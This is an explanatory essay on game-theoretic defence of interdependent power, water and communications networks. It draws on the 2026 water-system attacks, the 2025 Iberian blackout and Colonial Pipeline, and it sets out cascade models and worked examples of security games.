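# Game theory for protecting interdependent infrastructure against attack

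## Why treat power, water and communications as one security problem, and why use game theory?

Electricity, water, gas and communications reach most people through networks that depend on one another. Pumps need electricity, most large power stations need water for cooling, and the operators of both (the companies or public bodies that run them) send commands to their equipment over communications links. An attack on one network can therefore stop service on another and hurt people who had no say in how well the first network's operator guarded its equipment.

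Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide. Since the early 2000s, engineers, economists and computer scientists have applied it to attacks on infrastructure. Their models have a defender, who spends to keep service running, an attacker, who spends to disrupt it, and often several separate owners of connected networks. They use these models to work out where spending on protection does the most good, given that an attacker will look for whatever is left unprotected.

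### The attacks of summer 2026

A coordinated attack hit the control equipment of more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota on July 26 and 27, 2026, according to The Hacker News (2026). State officials count a system as "impacted" when investigators find evidence of malicious activity in it, whether or not anybody lost water (FOX 9, *Cyberattack targets 30+ water systems in Minnesota*).

Of the Minnesota cities that described their trouble publicly, Braham, with about 1,700 people, was hit hardest. Attackers shut down the operating controls, which stopped the well and the treatment plant and temporarily left the city with only the water in its tower, according to Stengle and Tucker's *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant* (2026). The city asked residents to use as little water as they could for a few hours. Crews restored a backup and restarted the plant in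 90 minutes, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*, and no one ran out of water because the tower usually holds about two days' drinking water. Plymouth, a city of about 80,000, found compromised controllers at two water towers and 14 sewer lift stations, disconnected them from the cellular network and ran them by hand until July 28. The city reported no effect on water levels or quality in *Communications restored at Plymouth water facilities* (2026).

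The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2026), reported on July 30 that attacks on the water sector had led to boil-water notices and sustained manual operation, but it did not say where. One likely case is Clayton County, Georgia, outside Atlanta, where a pump station failed at about 1 a.m. on July 27. *Expert says Georgia water system attack highlights critical security deficiencies* (Williams, 2026) reported that some customers had low pressure or no water until about 4 a.m. A boil-water advisory stayed in force until tests came back clean the next day. A week later, the county's water authority said that unauthorized cyber activity "may have caused or contributed to" the failure.

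SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports that by late August CISA had counted more than 100 internet-exposed water and wastewater systems that attackers targeted during July. Reports of such attacks had come from at least 12 states, and CISA judged that none of the attacks caused significant disruption. The headline refers to utilities, but the number of utilities may differ from the number of systems because one utility can own several exposed systems.

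In the incidents that the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency described on July 30, the attackers used a simple method. They found programmable logic controllers, the small rugged computers that run pumps and valves, connected to the open internet. They changed the controllers' network addresses and passwords, so the operators could no longer see or command their own equipment. Some utilities lost pressure and some had flooding. Minnesota has not published which controllers were involved there or how the attackers got in, so its cases may differ in detail.

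The evidence for the British case is weaker. Zorz (2026), in *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*, relayed a *Telegraph* report, based on unnamed sources, that suspected Iranian hackers had kept a power plant offline for four days in July. The energy minister, Michael Shanks, confirmed only that a cyber incident had affected a "small-scale energy generator", which he did not name. Nobody noticed any effect on the national supply. According to Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, the type of plant and the devices involved were still unknown in late August.

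Several officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that US intelligence agencies had assessed that Iran was probably behind the Minnesota attacks (*U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities*, 2026). Several agencies had signed the FBI's April warning, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), and updated it on July 22, four days before the attacks. But an intelligence assessment that officials pass to the press is weaker than a formal accusation, and as of August 12 the US government had not officially blamed anyone (McLaughlin, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, 2026). Minnesota's investigators had not established that one actor was behind all the incidents there, and President Trump blamed the state's own incompetence. Shanks did not name a culprit in the statement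 about the British plant either.

None of these reports describes a failure that spread from one kind of network to another. The water attacks stopped water equipment, and the British grid kept running without one small generator. Rob Lee, who runs the industrial security firm Dragos, told McLaughlin that he knew of victims outside the water sector, but he attributed this to operators in different sectors buying the same technology. Since the events of July 2026 did not show a failure spreading between networks, the argument for treating them as one problem has to rest on how they connect.

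### How the networks depend on one another

A pump with a controller attached is a small cyber-physical system, meaning physical equipment that computers and communication links monitor and control. Saman Zonouz, who teaches cybersecurity at Georgia Tech, compared the controller to a home thermostat in his interview with Williams. It takes readings and decides what to switch on, but it can also monitor water pressure and chlorine. Engineers often draw such a system as a set of coupled networks called layers. Pipes, wells and pumps make up one layer, and controllers, modems and operators' screens make up another. The pumps can stop because the control layer has stopped, with no damage to any pipe. Braham's crew got its plant running again by restoring a backup.

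*Identifying, Understanding, and Analyzing Critical Infrastructure Interdependencies*, by Steven Rinaldi, James Peerenboom and Terrence Kelly (2001), is the standard account of how infrastructures depend on one another. It distinguishes a dependency, which runs one way, from an interdependence, in which two networks each need something the other supplies, and it sorts interdependences into four kinds.

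Two infrastructures are physically interdependent when each needs the other's material output. A power station needs cooling water from the water company, for example, and the water company needs the station's electricity for its pumps. If either supply stops for long enough, the other stops too.

In cyber interdependence, systems supply each other with information. A one-way case occurred in Maple Plain, Minnesota, two weeks before the attacks. On July 11, the link between the city's water tower and its treatment plant failed, and the system lost pressure even though the water, pumps and tower were all in place. The city told customers to boil their water because a loss of pressure can let contaminants into the pipes. The City of Maple Plain's *Precautionary Boil Water Advisory* (2026) attributes the incident to a communication failure and mentions no attacker.

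Geographic interdependence means that parts of different infrastructures are close together. If a power cable and a fibre-optic line cross a river under the same bridge, one explosion can cut both. This kind of interdependence doesn't fit the general definition well, because neither line supplies the other. Rinaldi and his co-authors included it because a single local event can change the state of both.

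They called every other kind of interdependence logical, and it mostly works through human decisions, markets and law. Their example was the Californian power crisis that began in 2000. After deregulation, the state's utilities had to buy electricity at market prices while a freeze limited what they could charge customers. Wholesale prices soared, the utilities' credit collapsed, and the financial failure led to an electricity shortage without any physical attack on the grid. Most game models cover only physical and cyber interdependence, which are easy to draw as links between two networks, so they leave out a route by which real outages have spread.

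The July attacks do not fit exactly under any of the four headings. The thirty Minnesota towns do not share a water main, but they had similar types of exposed control equipment, so an attacker who had learned to tamper with it in one town could do the same in the next. Engineers call this common-cause failure, and it crosses sectors easily because power grids and refineries use the same sorts of controllers as waterworks. On August 19, the National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) and other agencies warned that attackers were using AI-written scripts to study one family of Siemens controllers across energy, water, chemicals and manufacturing.

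Opinions differ on how serious the threat is. Graeme Stewart of the security company Check Point argued in an interview for *Wake-Up Call for CNI After Iranian Attack Shuts Down UK Power Plant* (Muncaster, 2026) that Britain's services are so "interconnected and dependent on one another" that a serious attack on one could cause disruption far beyond it. John Gallagher of Viakoo, another security firm, told SecureWorld that a successful attack on one small utility poses no broad public threat, because water infrastructure is so scattered and varied. They can both be right. Losing Braham's plant does little harm outside Braham, but losing the substation that feeds a city's pumps, telephone exchanges and gas compressors would do a great deal. An operator looking only at its own network can't tell which of its components would cause such widespread harm if they were lost.

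### Why an attacker is different from a storm

Kevin Morley of the American Water Works Association, which represents water utilities, told McLaughlin that utilities can't stop attackers from coming any more than they can "mitigate or stop a hurricane", and so have to manage vulnerabilities and consequences. This is sound advice for a town like Braham, but the comparison is misleading for estimating risk because attackers, unlike hurricanes, can look for the weakest target.

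Suppose ten towns each have a water controller on the open internet, and in each of the past twenty years somebody has broken into one of the ten. On that record, each town's risk is 10% a year. Now five towns take their controllers offline. An attacker who wants one success a year will choose among the other five, so each of them faces a 20% risk. If the damage came from lightning, their risk would stay at 10%. If nine towns disconnect, the tenth should expect a break-in every year. Although the record is accurate, a forecast of 10% based on it is too low by a factor of two when five towns remain connected and by a factor of ten when only one does.

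Past frequencies can also overstate the risk. If all ten towns disconnect, the attacker may give up, and the old 10% is then far too high. A power station that has never been attacked has a historical frequency of zero, but that doesn't mean it is safe if it has just become the easiest target left.

Zonouz's group found more than 7,000 controllers open to the internet, in water plants, hospitals, airports and the energy sector, and warned the owners. About 30% came off the public internet. That helped the owners who acted, but anyone who scans for the remaining devices, roughly 4,900, can still find them.

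It is debatable how well the July attackers fit this picture. Nate George, the mayor of Braham, thought they had not singled out his town but were after exposed devices wherever they found them. An expert who spoke to McLaughlin anonymously called the campaign "opportunistic". Attacking wherever there is no defence is the crudest kind of response to the defence. Many game models instead assume an opponent who studies how the networks fit together and strikes the component whose loss does the most harm. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group with links to China, might be closer to that. US officials have warned for years that it is hiding inside American infrastructure, perhaps to cause havoc in a future conflict.

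### The basic ideas of game theory

An invented example illustrates most of the vocabulary. A water utility has two sites to protect, a pumping station and the radio link between its treatment plant and its tower. Its one security crew can watch one site each night, and an attacker can strike one site. A strike on the watched site fails. If the site is unwatched, a strike on the pumping station interrupts the town's service for 12 hours, and a strike on the radio link interrupts it for 6.

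| Hours of service lost | Attacker strikes the pumps | Attacker strikes the link |
|---|---|---|
| Crew watches the pumps | 0 | 6 |
| Crew watches the link | 12 | 0 |

The players are the parties whose choices affect the result, here the utility as defender and the attacker. A strategy is a player's full plan of action. In this game that means picking a site, but in a game with several stages it has to cover every situation the player might face. A payoff is what a player gets from a given combination of choices. Here it is the number of hours in the table, which the attacker wants to raise and the utility wants to lower.

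This is a zero-sum game because whatever one player gains, the other loses. Many real conflicts are not zero-sum. The July attackers, for example, got national headlines from outages that mostly meant some hours of manual work for the utilities. Treating the headlines and the extra work as equal and opposite in a model would misrepresent the outcome for both sides.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. No fixed pair of choices in the table is an equilibrium. If the crew always watches the pumps, the attacker strikes the link. The crew would then do better to watch the link, but if it did, the attacker would do better to strike the pumps, and the crew would have reason to move back.

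The solution is a mixed strategy, a choice made at random with fixed probabilities so that the opponent cannot predict it. Suppose the crew watches the pumps on two nights in three, chosen at random, and the link on the others. A strike on the pumps then succeeds one time in three, and the utility loses 12 hours when it does, an average of 4 hours per strike. A strike on the link succeeds two times in three and loses the utility 6 hours, which also averages 4. The attacker can't raise the average above 4 by changing targets, but can keep it from falling below 4 by striking the link two times in three. The less valuable site draws most of the attacks because the crew spends most of its time at the other one.

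In a Stackelberg game, one player commits first and the other observes this and responds. Suppose the utility spends its patrol money on one strong fence, which anyone can see from the road. If it fences the link, the attacker strikes the pumps and the town loses 12 hours. If it fences the pumps, the attacker strikes the link and the town loses 6. The utility therefore fences the pumps, and the town loses 2 hours more than it would with the unpredictable patrol. If the utility instead kept the patrol and published its two-in-three odds, the town would still lose only 4 hours, as long as each night's draw stayed secret.

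In a game with several stages, a player can make an empty threat. For example, a power company might announce that it will not reconnect any water utility attacked through a controller the utility should have secured. If the water utility believed this, it might pay to secure its controllers. But after an attack the power company would need its cooling water back, so it would reconnect the pumps, and a sensible water utility knows this in advance. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, every later move must be the best one for the player when the time comes to make it, which rules out any outcome that depends on the water utility believing the threat.

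### Robustness and resilience

The example so far gives the hours lost but not how they are lost. On a graph of service over time, with 100% as normal, an attack appears as a dip. Robustness is the ability to keep working through an attack without repair, so a more robust system has a shallower dip. Resilience is the ability to limit the loss of service and recover after an attack succeeds. Engineers commonly measure it by the area of the dip, which reflects both depth and duration.

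A plant that loses less of its supply in an attack can take longer to recover. For example, Plant A has two wells, and an attack disables one of them for ten hours, until a spare part arrives. Plant B has only one well, so the attack stops its whole supply, but a crew restarts the well in three hours.

| Time after the attack | Output of plant A | Output of plant B |
|---|---|---|
| First 3 hours | 50% | 0% |
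| Hours 3 to 10 | 50% | 100% |
| After 10 hours | 100% | 100% |
| Total loss, in hours of full output | 5 | 3 |

Plant A is more robust, but plant B loses less. If each plant had a tower holding four hours of normal demand, plant B's customers would notice nothing, because the tower would cover all three hours. Plant A's tower would make up the missing half for eight hours and then run empty, leaving two hours at half supply.

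The shape of a supply curve depends on whose supply it tracks. Output at Braham's treatment plant fell to zero and came back in 90 minutes, but supply at the taps hardly changed because two days of water was stored overhead, though people were asked to use less. If the *Telegraph* is right, the British plant's output was zero for four days, while the national supply curve stayed flat. Clayton County's curve would have two steps, a few hours of weak or missing supply for some customers and then a longer period in which water came out of the tap but people had to boil it. How much that second period counts as lost service is a judgement, and a model's results will depend on it.

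### What the games are for

The oldest use of game theory here is deciding where to defend. The utility with one crew and two sites is a simplified version of a government or company with a fixed budget and several interdependent networks to protect. Which site to watch in one network may depend on how its failure would affect another.

Defenders must also decide what to build. Braham's tower did more for its residents that Monday than any firewall, but towers are expensive, and the same money might buy stronger controls, a spare link or a faster repair crew. As with the fence, it matters how much of the result the attacker can see.

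Defenders must also decide how to respond during an attack. Plymouth's staff disconnected their controllers from the cellular network, losing remote control of two towers and 14 lift stations while they removed the intruder. They could have waited to learn more, at the risk of losing more sites. Defenders face this kind of choice repeatedly during an attack, each time with slightly more information and less working equipment.

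Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told McLaughlin that he had kept remote monitoring out of his plant because securing it would take too much time, money and expertise. Others accepted the risk for the sake of convenience, in a sector without the mandatory security requirements that power companies face. When an operator saves money by accepting that risk, neighbours and customers who never agreed to it can bear part of the losses from an outage. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit that one party's choice imposes on others who had no say in it. How far it leads separate owners to spend too little on security, and what would change their minds, depends more on the owners' incentives than on the attacker's.

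## How does a failure cross from one network to another?

A game about coupled networks needs a rule that converts each attack into an amount of lost service, so that both players can compare targets. The rule has to cover the cascade, in which each failure causes the next. Some modellers treat every component as either working or failed, others give each network a percentage of lost function, and others calculate the flows of power, water and gas. The same attack can look catastrophic in one of these models and harmless in another.

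### Rounds of failure in two coupled networks

The best-known model comes from statistical physics, in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009) by Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues. *A Survey of Interdependency Models for Critical Infrastructure Networks* (2017) describes it as a response to the Italian blackout of 2003. Each network consists of nodes and links, such as power stations and the lines between them. Each node in the power network is paired with one in the communications network, and the two depend on each other. A node works only if its partner works and it still has a path to the main body of its own network. Physicists call this mutual percolation, after the study of how liquid finds a connected path through porous material.

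An invented example with six pairs illustrates the rounds of failure. Each station powers the computer with the same number, which in turn controls that station. Power lines connect the stations in the order 1–2–4–5–6, and station 3 connects only to station 2. Data cables connect the computers in the order 5–3–1–2–6–4. The attacker destroys station 3.

| Round | What stops | Why | Pairs still working |
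|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Station 3, then computer 3 | The attack destroys the station that powered the computer | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 |
| 2 | Computer 5, then station 5 | Computer 5 reached the others only through computer 3 | 1, 2, 4, 6 |
| 3 | Station 6, then computer 6 | Station 6 reached the others only through station 5 | 1, 2, 4 |
| 4 | Computer 4, then station 4 | Computer 4 reached the others only through computer 6 | 1, 2 |

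Pairs 1 and 2 have a direct link in both networks, so the cascade stops there, after four of the six pairs have failed. On the power company's map, station 3 is a dead end whose loss would cut off no other station, so a defender would need both maps to see that it was worth defending.

Buldyrev and colleagues solved the model exactly for very large networks with links placed at random. Suppose each node has *a* links on average, and a random failure leaves a fraction *p* of the nodes standing. In a single network, a node belongs to the main cluster if it survived the initial failure and at least one of its links leads into that cluster. If the cluster holds a fraction *S* of the original nodes, the chance of having such a link is 1 − e^(−aS), which gives

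S = p(1 − e^(−aS)).

In a coupled pair a node needs a link into the surviving cluster in both networks, so the factor in brackets appears twice:

S = p(1 − e^(−aS))².

A single network keeps a main cluster as long as *p* is above 1/a, while the coupled pair needs *p* above 2.4554/a. With four links per node, the thresholds are 25% and about 61%, so the single network can lose almost three-quarters of its nodes before it falls apart, but the pair can lose only about 39%. Solving the two equations for four links per node gives the sizes of the surviving cluster.

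| Nodes left after the initial failure | Main cluster, one network alone | Main cluster, coupled pair |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87% | 84% |
| 70% | 65% | 56% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 61% | 54% | 0% |
| 30% | 9% | 0% |

As the initial failure grows, a single network's main cluster shrinks smoothly towards nothing, but a coupled pair's drops from 37% of nodes to zero when the failure takes one more node in a hundred. If 61% of nodes are left and the main cluster has shrunk to 10% of the original total, a node has a 33% chance of a link into the cluster in one network, but only an 11% chance of a link in both, which it needs in a coupled pair. With 61% of nodes left, the pair's cluster can hold at most 6.6% of the total. By the same calculation, a cluster of 6.6% shrinks to 3.3%, and so on towards zero. In a single network, a cluster of 10% would grow, because it could hold 20%. A coupled pair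 therefore has no small stable cluster to shrink to, so it collapses completely once the large one fails.

A single network with a few very well-connected hubs is hard to break up through random failures, because the hubs hold the rest together. Coupling two such networks reverses this advantage, since a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail with it. Buldyrev and colleagues found that, for the same average number of links, coupled pairs with a more unequal spread of links broke up after fewer random failures.

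Applying these results to a real water company requires care. The initial failures are random, and an attacker who chose the nodes could do the same damage with fewer. Real networks also follow streets and rivers. *Cascading Failures in Interdependent Lattice Networks* (2012) reports a threshold of 68.3% for two large square grids in which a node's partner can be anywhere on the other grid. The most doubtful assumption is that a node fails as soon as its partner does, since a pumping station with a diesel generator can keep running after it loses grid power.

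### Partial losses

Input-output inoperability models replace the choice between working and dead with a percentage. Haimes and Jiang developed them in 2001, according to *Resilience of critical structures, infrastructures and communities* (2022), by adapting the economist Wassily Leontief's tables of what industries buy from one another. The model is a single equation:

q = A∗q + c∗

Here q lists each network's inoperability, the fraction of its normal service it has lost, and c∗ lists the losses the attack causes directly. Each entry in the table A∗ gives the fraction of service that one network would lose if another stopped completely.

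Take a power company and a water company. Suppose a total loss of power would cost the water company half its service, because diesel pumps would carry the rest. Suppose a total loss of water would cost the power company a fifth of its service, because only some of its stations use the company's water for cooling. An attack knocks out 30% of the power supply and doesn't touch the water company directly. Then

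power loss = 0.2 × water loss + 0.3
water loss = 0.5 × power loss

Substituting the second line into the first gives a power loss of 0.3 ÷ 0.9, or 33.3%, and a water loss of 16.7%. *Fuzzy Consensus and Synchronization* (2011) presents the same model as a series of steps. Power drops by 30%, so water drops by 15%. The shortage of cooling water raises the power loss to 33%, which raises the water loss to 16.5%. The losses settle because each round adds only a tenth (0.2 × 0.5) of what the previous round added.

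If the attack had hit 30% of the water supply instead, water would have lost 33.3% and power only 6.7%. A defender who cares equally about the two services should therefore protect power first. Game-theoretic analysis depends on this kind of result, which the model produces from four coefficients without a map of the networks.

The drawback is that every effect is linear, so an attack twice as large always does exactly twice the harm. If the attacker in the example disabled all of the power supply, the equation would give a power loss of 111%. It also has no tipping point like the one in mutual percolation. *A framework for modeling interdependencies among households, businesses, and infrastructure systems* (2020) found the approach effective for linking households and firms to their suppliers, but warns that real production can involve non-linear factors that such a model can't easily describe.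 For instance, when half the city loses power, a pump is on a circuit that either still has current or doesn't, so it doesn't run at half speed.

A more basic problem arises when analysts fill in A∗ from national economic statistics. In the formulas given by *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input-Output Methods for Natural Hazard-Induced Power Outage* (2025), each entry becomes the share of one sector's output that another sector buys, and c∗ becomes a fall in final demand. The equation therefore tracks lost orders, which travel from customer back to supplier. If power stations buy 5% of a water company's output, a total blackout lowers the water company's output by 5% through that entry, although its pumps have no electricity. Dietzenbacher and Miller argued in 2015 that this version is just Leontief's original model with the results divided by normal output, and *An Inquiry Into The Economic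 Linkages Between The Swedish Air Transport Sector* (2023) works through their critique line by line. This version is a reasonable way to estimate what a blackout costs suppliers, but deciding which pump to protect requires estimates of the physical coefficients, which operators rarely publish.

### Flows, pressure and time

When a power line fails, its current immediately shifts to the remaining paths in proportions set by physics. Engineers often approximate this with the "DC power flow" equations, in which the power on a line equals the difference between the phase angles at its two ends divided by the line's reactance. A phase angle measures how far the voltage wave at one place is ahead of the wave at another, and reactance is the line's opposition to alternating current.

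Suppose three identical lines carry 300 MW from a power station to a city, and each can safely carry 140 MW. The lines share the load equally, 100 MW each. If one fails, the other two must carry 150 MW each, which is over their limit, so protective switches disconnect them and the city loses power. A model based only on the map would show the city still connected by two lines.

Overloads like this can also cause failures far away. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues point out in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (2014) that the next component to fail in a power grid may be hundreds of miles away, whereas in a model where failures spread from neighbour to neighbour it is always an adjacent one.

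State-space models add time. The state is a list of physical quantities, such as the pressure in a gas main or the water in a tower, and the model updates the list step by step. For a tower the rule is simple:

water next hour = water now + water pumped in − water used

If a town uses 100 cubic metres of water an hour, a tower holding 600 cubic metres can supply it for six hours after the pumps lose power. The taps keep running through a four-hour blackout but are dry for the last four hours of a ten-hour one. Under mutual percolation, the waterworks would count as failed in both cases. The game over gas, power and water in the next section uses physical quantities like these. Stored water and battery charge also matter when an attacker moves through the layers step by step, because each hour of supply gives the defender another hour to act.

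### Does coupling make networks more fragile?

The city with three lines would have kept 280 MW of its 300 if a control centre had seen the overload and cut the city's demand by 20 MW, leaving the two surviving lines to carry 140 MW each. To do this, the control centre needs working communications with the lines and with switches in the city. A connection between the power layer and the control layer can therefore spread failures, but it also lets operators stop them. Mutual percolation models only the harm that connections do, so in that model the best number of connections is always zero.

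In a 2017 paper, Korkali and colleagues tested what happens when a model includes the benefit of connecting a power grid to a communications network. They started with a model of the Polish power grid with 2,383 nodes and 2,886 lines, and made a communications network by copying it and rewiring 10% of the links at random. They then connected a chosen fraction of the power nodes to their communications partners, knocked out 5% of the nodes at random, and ran each case 1,000 times. After every simulated minute, a control centre collected readings from the nodes it could reach and calculated the smallest cuts in supply and demand that would relieve the overloaded lines.

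This controlled grid had three versions. In the most favourable, communications nodes have reliable batteries and never fail. In the middle one, a communications node fails with a probability equal to the share of local demand that has lost power. In the harshest, the generators and customers at a node also stop as soon as its communications partner does. In the favourable and middle versions, the grid became steadily more robust as coupling increased, up to full coupling. In the harshest version, more coupling made the grid steadily less robust, as it did in a mutual percolation model run for comparison. The middle version was also more robust than the uncoupled grid on four artificial networks of the same size.

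But with no communications network at all, the Polish grid was much more fragile when the simulation included power flows than when failures simply spread between neighbours.

*Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) finds instead that an intermediate amount of coupling is best. Its two networks resemble neighbouring power grids that can take some of each other's load. Raising the connection level from 0.0005 to 0.075 cut the chance of a large cascade in one network by 70%, because the other absorbed excess load. Above the optimal level, problems spreading from the other network outweighed this benefit. This coupling differs from that between a grid and the control system that runs it, because the two grids lend each other capacity.

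*Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of the field, traces the disagreement about coupled power and communications networks to one assumption. If losing a control unit doesn't disable the power station it serves, robustness rises with coupling, and if it does, robustness falls. That seems right, and it means an operator can settle much of the question by testing whether a substation keeps running on its last settings or shuts down when its communications link fails.

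However, none of these simulations includes an intruder in the communications network. In the Polish study, a communications node either works or fails. The attackers in July 2026 took over controllers that were working, and each new remote connection is another they might find. Korkali and colleagues acknowledged that automation may let a cyberattack reach more of the critical components. Their finding that full coupling is best applies to breakdowns, not attacks.

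### The Iberian blackout

On April 28, 2025, at 12:33 p.m., mainland Spain and Portugal lost grid power entirely. The blackout affected about 60 million people, and restoring supply took between six and 24 hours, according to *Consequences of the Iberian Blackout Stretch across Europe*, an analysis from the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM. As far as anyone has found, it was not an attack. The Spanish government's inquiry, published in June 2025 by La Moncloa, the prime minister's office, found no sign of a cyberattack at the companies it examined. Researchers can therefore use the blackout to test models of cascades, but not models of attackers.

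The power failure stayed inside the electricity network and took about half a minute. According to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, generators supplying 355 MW disconnected in Granada at 12:32:57. Nineteen seconds later Badajoz lost 727 MW, and one second after that five provinces, from Huelva on the south coast to Segovia, north of Madrid, lost another 928 MW. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026) reported that the panel's coordinator, Klaus Kaschnitz, put the point of no return at 12:33:18.

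The cause was high voltage. Generators help hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of the power in an alternating-current grid that moves back and forth without doing useful work. When the voltage rose too far, protective equipment disconnected some generators. Those generators stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected.

Mutual percolation doesn't describe the Iberian blackout, because the generators didn't fail by being cut off from the main body of the grid. Flow models correctly show that failures can jump across a country. But the DC approximation in the Polish study holds every voltage at its normal level and sets reactive power to zero, which Korkali and colleagues called "not a particularly good assumption". A simulation built on it could not have produced this blackout. Cutting demand, which saves the city with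 three lines, also failed in Iberia. The Spanish inquiry concluded that the automatic cuts may have added to the problem, since lightly loaded lines push voltage up.

These events give some support for closer coupling between the grid and its controls. Spain had shunt reactors that could have absorbed more reactive power, but staff had to switch them by hand. ENTSO-E found that about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32 and the rest could not be connected in time. Faster automatic switching might have helped, although the panel blamed a combination of causes, not just this one.

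The failure then spread to telecommunications after a delay. Portugal's communications regulator found that the prolonged power cut disrupted both mobile and fixed networks, according to Lusa's *Anacom calls for better public warning in future blackouts* (2025). Access to the emergency number 112 was severely restricted on fixed lines, but calls got through wherever at least one mobile network was still running. Phone masts usually have batteries, and Portugal has about two dozen mobile diesel generators, according to INESC TEC's *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula*. A single operator may need up to 5,000 masts, so most had only their batteries for backup. A state-space model that tracks battery charge therefore fits this better than a model in which masts fail as soon as the grid does.

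Communications problems also slowed the return of power. The Spanish inquiry found that several distribution companies could not operate some of their substations remotely, even after the voltage had come back, and had to send crews. Control centres struggled to reach crews in the field and, in at least one case, the national grid operator struggled to reach the distributors' control centres. This was a true interdependence, but the communications failures lengthened an outage that had already reached its full extent, whereas in mutual percolation they bring down more power stations. They therefore reduced the grid's resilience rather than its robustness.

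Transport stopped more abruptly. According to PISM, all trains and metros halted, traffic lights went out and most flights were cancelled. The evidence on water is limited. Energetski portal, a trade site, mentions a loss of water supply but gives no details. According to Enlit World, Portugal's grid operator put water supply among its first priorities for reconnection, along with hospitals and transport.

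Most of the remedies since then try to delay the spread of a failure from one network to the next. The European panel wants telecommunications to keep working for at least 24 hours in a widespread outage, ECO News reported. In June 2026 the Spanish digital ministry set out a decree requiring backup power for phone masts, which is to benefit 50% of the population in the first year, 65% in the second and 75% in the third (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital, 2026). A Portuguese parliamentary working group proposed 72 hours of backup for hospitals and 24 for other critical infrastructure, according to Euronews' *'It felt like the world was ending'* (2026). In the models' terms, a battery removes a dependency only until its charge runs out, so an attacker who can keep the power off for longer restores the dependency.

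### Colonial Pipeline

In the American case, a company stopped its own pipeline after an attack on its office network. On May 7, 2021, an employee in the control centre of Colonial Pipeline, a fuel carrier, found a ransom note on an office computer, and the operations supervisor halted the pipeline to isolate its control systems. According to Breaking Defense (2021), the malware never directly affected those systems, and the line carried some 45% of the East Coast's fuel. The shutdown closed 5,500 miles of pipe serving about 260 delivery points, according to CyOTE (2025), a security programme at Idaho National Laboratory. KVIA's *Colonial Pipeline CEO grilled on Capitol Hill after crippling ransomware attack* reported that the shutdown lasted six days and led to panic buying and empty petrol stations across the Southeast.

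The failure crossed through a person's decision, which makes the dependency a logical one. No pump lost power and no valve lost its controller, so none of the three kinds of model would have predicted the failure from a map of the pipes and cables. Drivers' decisions then added to the shortage, as panic buying emptied the stations faster than the missing deliveries alone would have.

Colonial Pipeline's chief executive, Joseph Blount, testified that the supervisor acted to keep the malware out of the control network, "if it had not already" got in, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Senators query Colonial Pipeline CEO about cyberattack shutdown*. That uncertainty helps explain the shutdown. Suppose a precautionary stop means losing six days of deliveries, and an intruder in the control network could cause damage that takes 60 days to repair. Stopping is then the better choice if the supervisor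 thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the intruder is already there. With a ransom note on the screen and no quick way to check, many people would put the chance higher. E&E News' *Colonial touts cyber ‘best practices.’ It was still hacked* noted that the company's explanations left open why an attack on office systems had threatened the controls so seriously.

Colonial ran some segments by hand, but many of the older workers who knew how had been retiring, and executives decided it would be faster to pay the ransom and restart the computerised controls. Better separation between the office and control networks would have lowered the risk of spread that the supervisor had to weigh. The Spanish inquiry found that some of the power companies it examined had not separated theirs well enough either.

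## Where should one defender spend a limited budget across coupled networks?

A defender who has a model of how failures spread can count the harm an attack does in other networks as part of the target's value. Counting that harm changes where the guard should stand, even in a game with one guard and two sites.

Suppose the guard can protect either a substation or a pumping station, and the public loses 10 if the substation goes down and 4 if the pumping station does. The other rules are the same as in the earlier patrol game. If the guard is at the substation with probability *p*, the expected loss is 10(1 − *p*) from a strike there and 4*p* from a strike on the pumping station. As before, the guard does best to make the two equal, by setting *p* = 10/14, or 71%. The expected loss from either strike is then 2.86.

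Now suppose the substation cools its transformers with water from the pumps and can carry only half its load without it. The pumps are then worth 9, with 4 for the water and 5 for half the substation. Setting 10(1 − p) equal to 9p gives p = 10/19, or 53%, and an expected loss of 4.74.

| Defender's belief about the pumps | Nights at the substation | Loss if the attacker strikes the substation | Loss if the attacker strikes the pumps |
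|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 4, with no effect on the substation | 10 in 14 | 2.86 | 6.43 |
| Worth 9 (correct) | 10 in 19 | 4.74 | 4.74 |
| Worth 14, because the whole substation would stop | 10 in 24 | 5.83 | 3.75 |

A defender who ignores the dependence loses 6.43, which is 36% more than necessary. Overestimating it also increases the loss, because the guard then leaves the substation too often.

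If the attacker doesn't know about the cooling water either, this helps the defender less than one would expect. An attacker who also thinks the pumps are worth 4 will strike them ten times in 14 in the equilibrium of the game it believes it is playing, because the guard is seldom there. The average loss is then 5.41, still more than a defender who understood the dependence would suffer against a fully informed attacker.

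The defender would lose nothing by publishing the guard's odds here, as in the patrol game. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) note in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that this holds in any finite two-player zero-sum game. Los Angeles airport and the US air marshals have used randomised schedules from security games that are not zero-sum. In such games the result needs extra conditions, and it can fail when the attacker strikes several targets at once.

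### Putting a value on each site

Letchford and Vorobeychik (2012), in *Computing Optimal Security Strategies for Interdependent Assets*, give the general form of the sum that made the pumps worth 9. They separate a site's intrinsic worth, the loss if it alone fails, from its indirect worth, the loss it causes elsewhere:

value of a site = its own worth + the sum, over all other sites, of (chance that the failure reaches that site × that site's worth)

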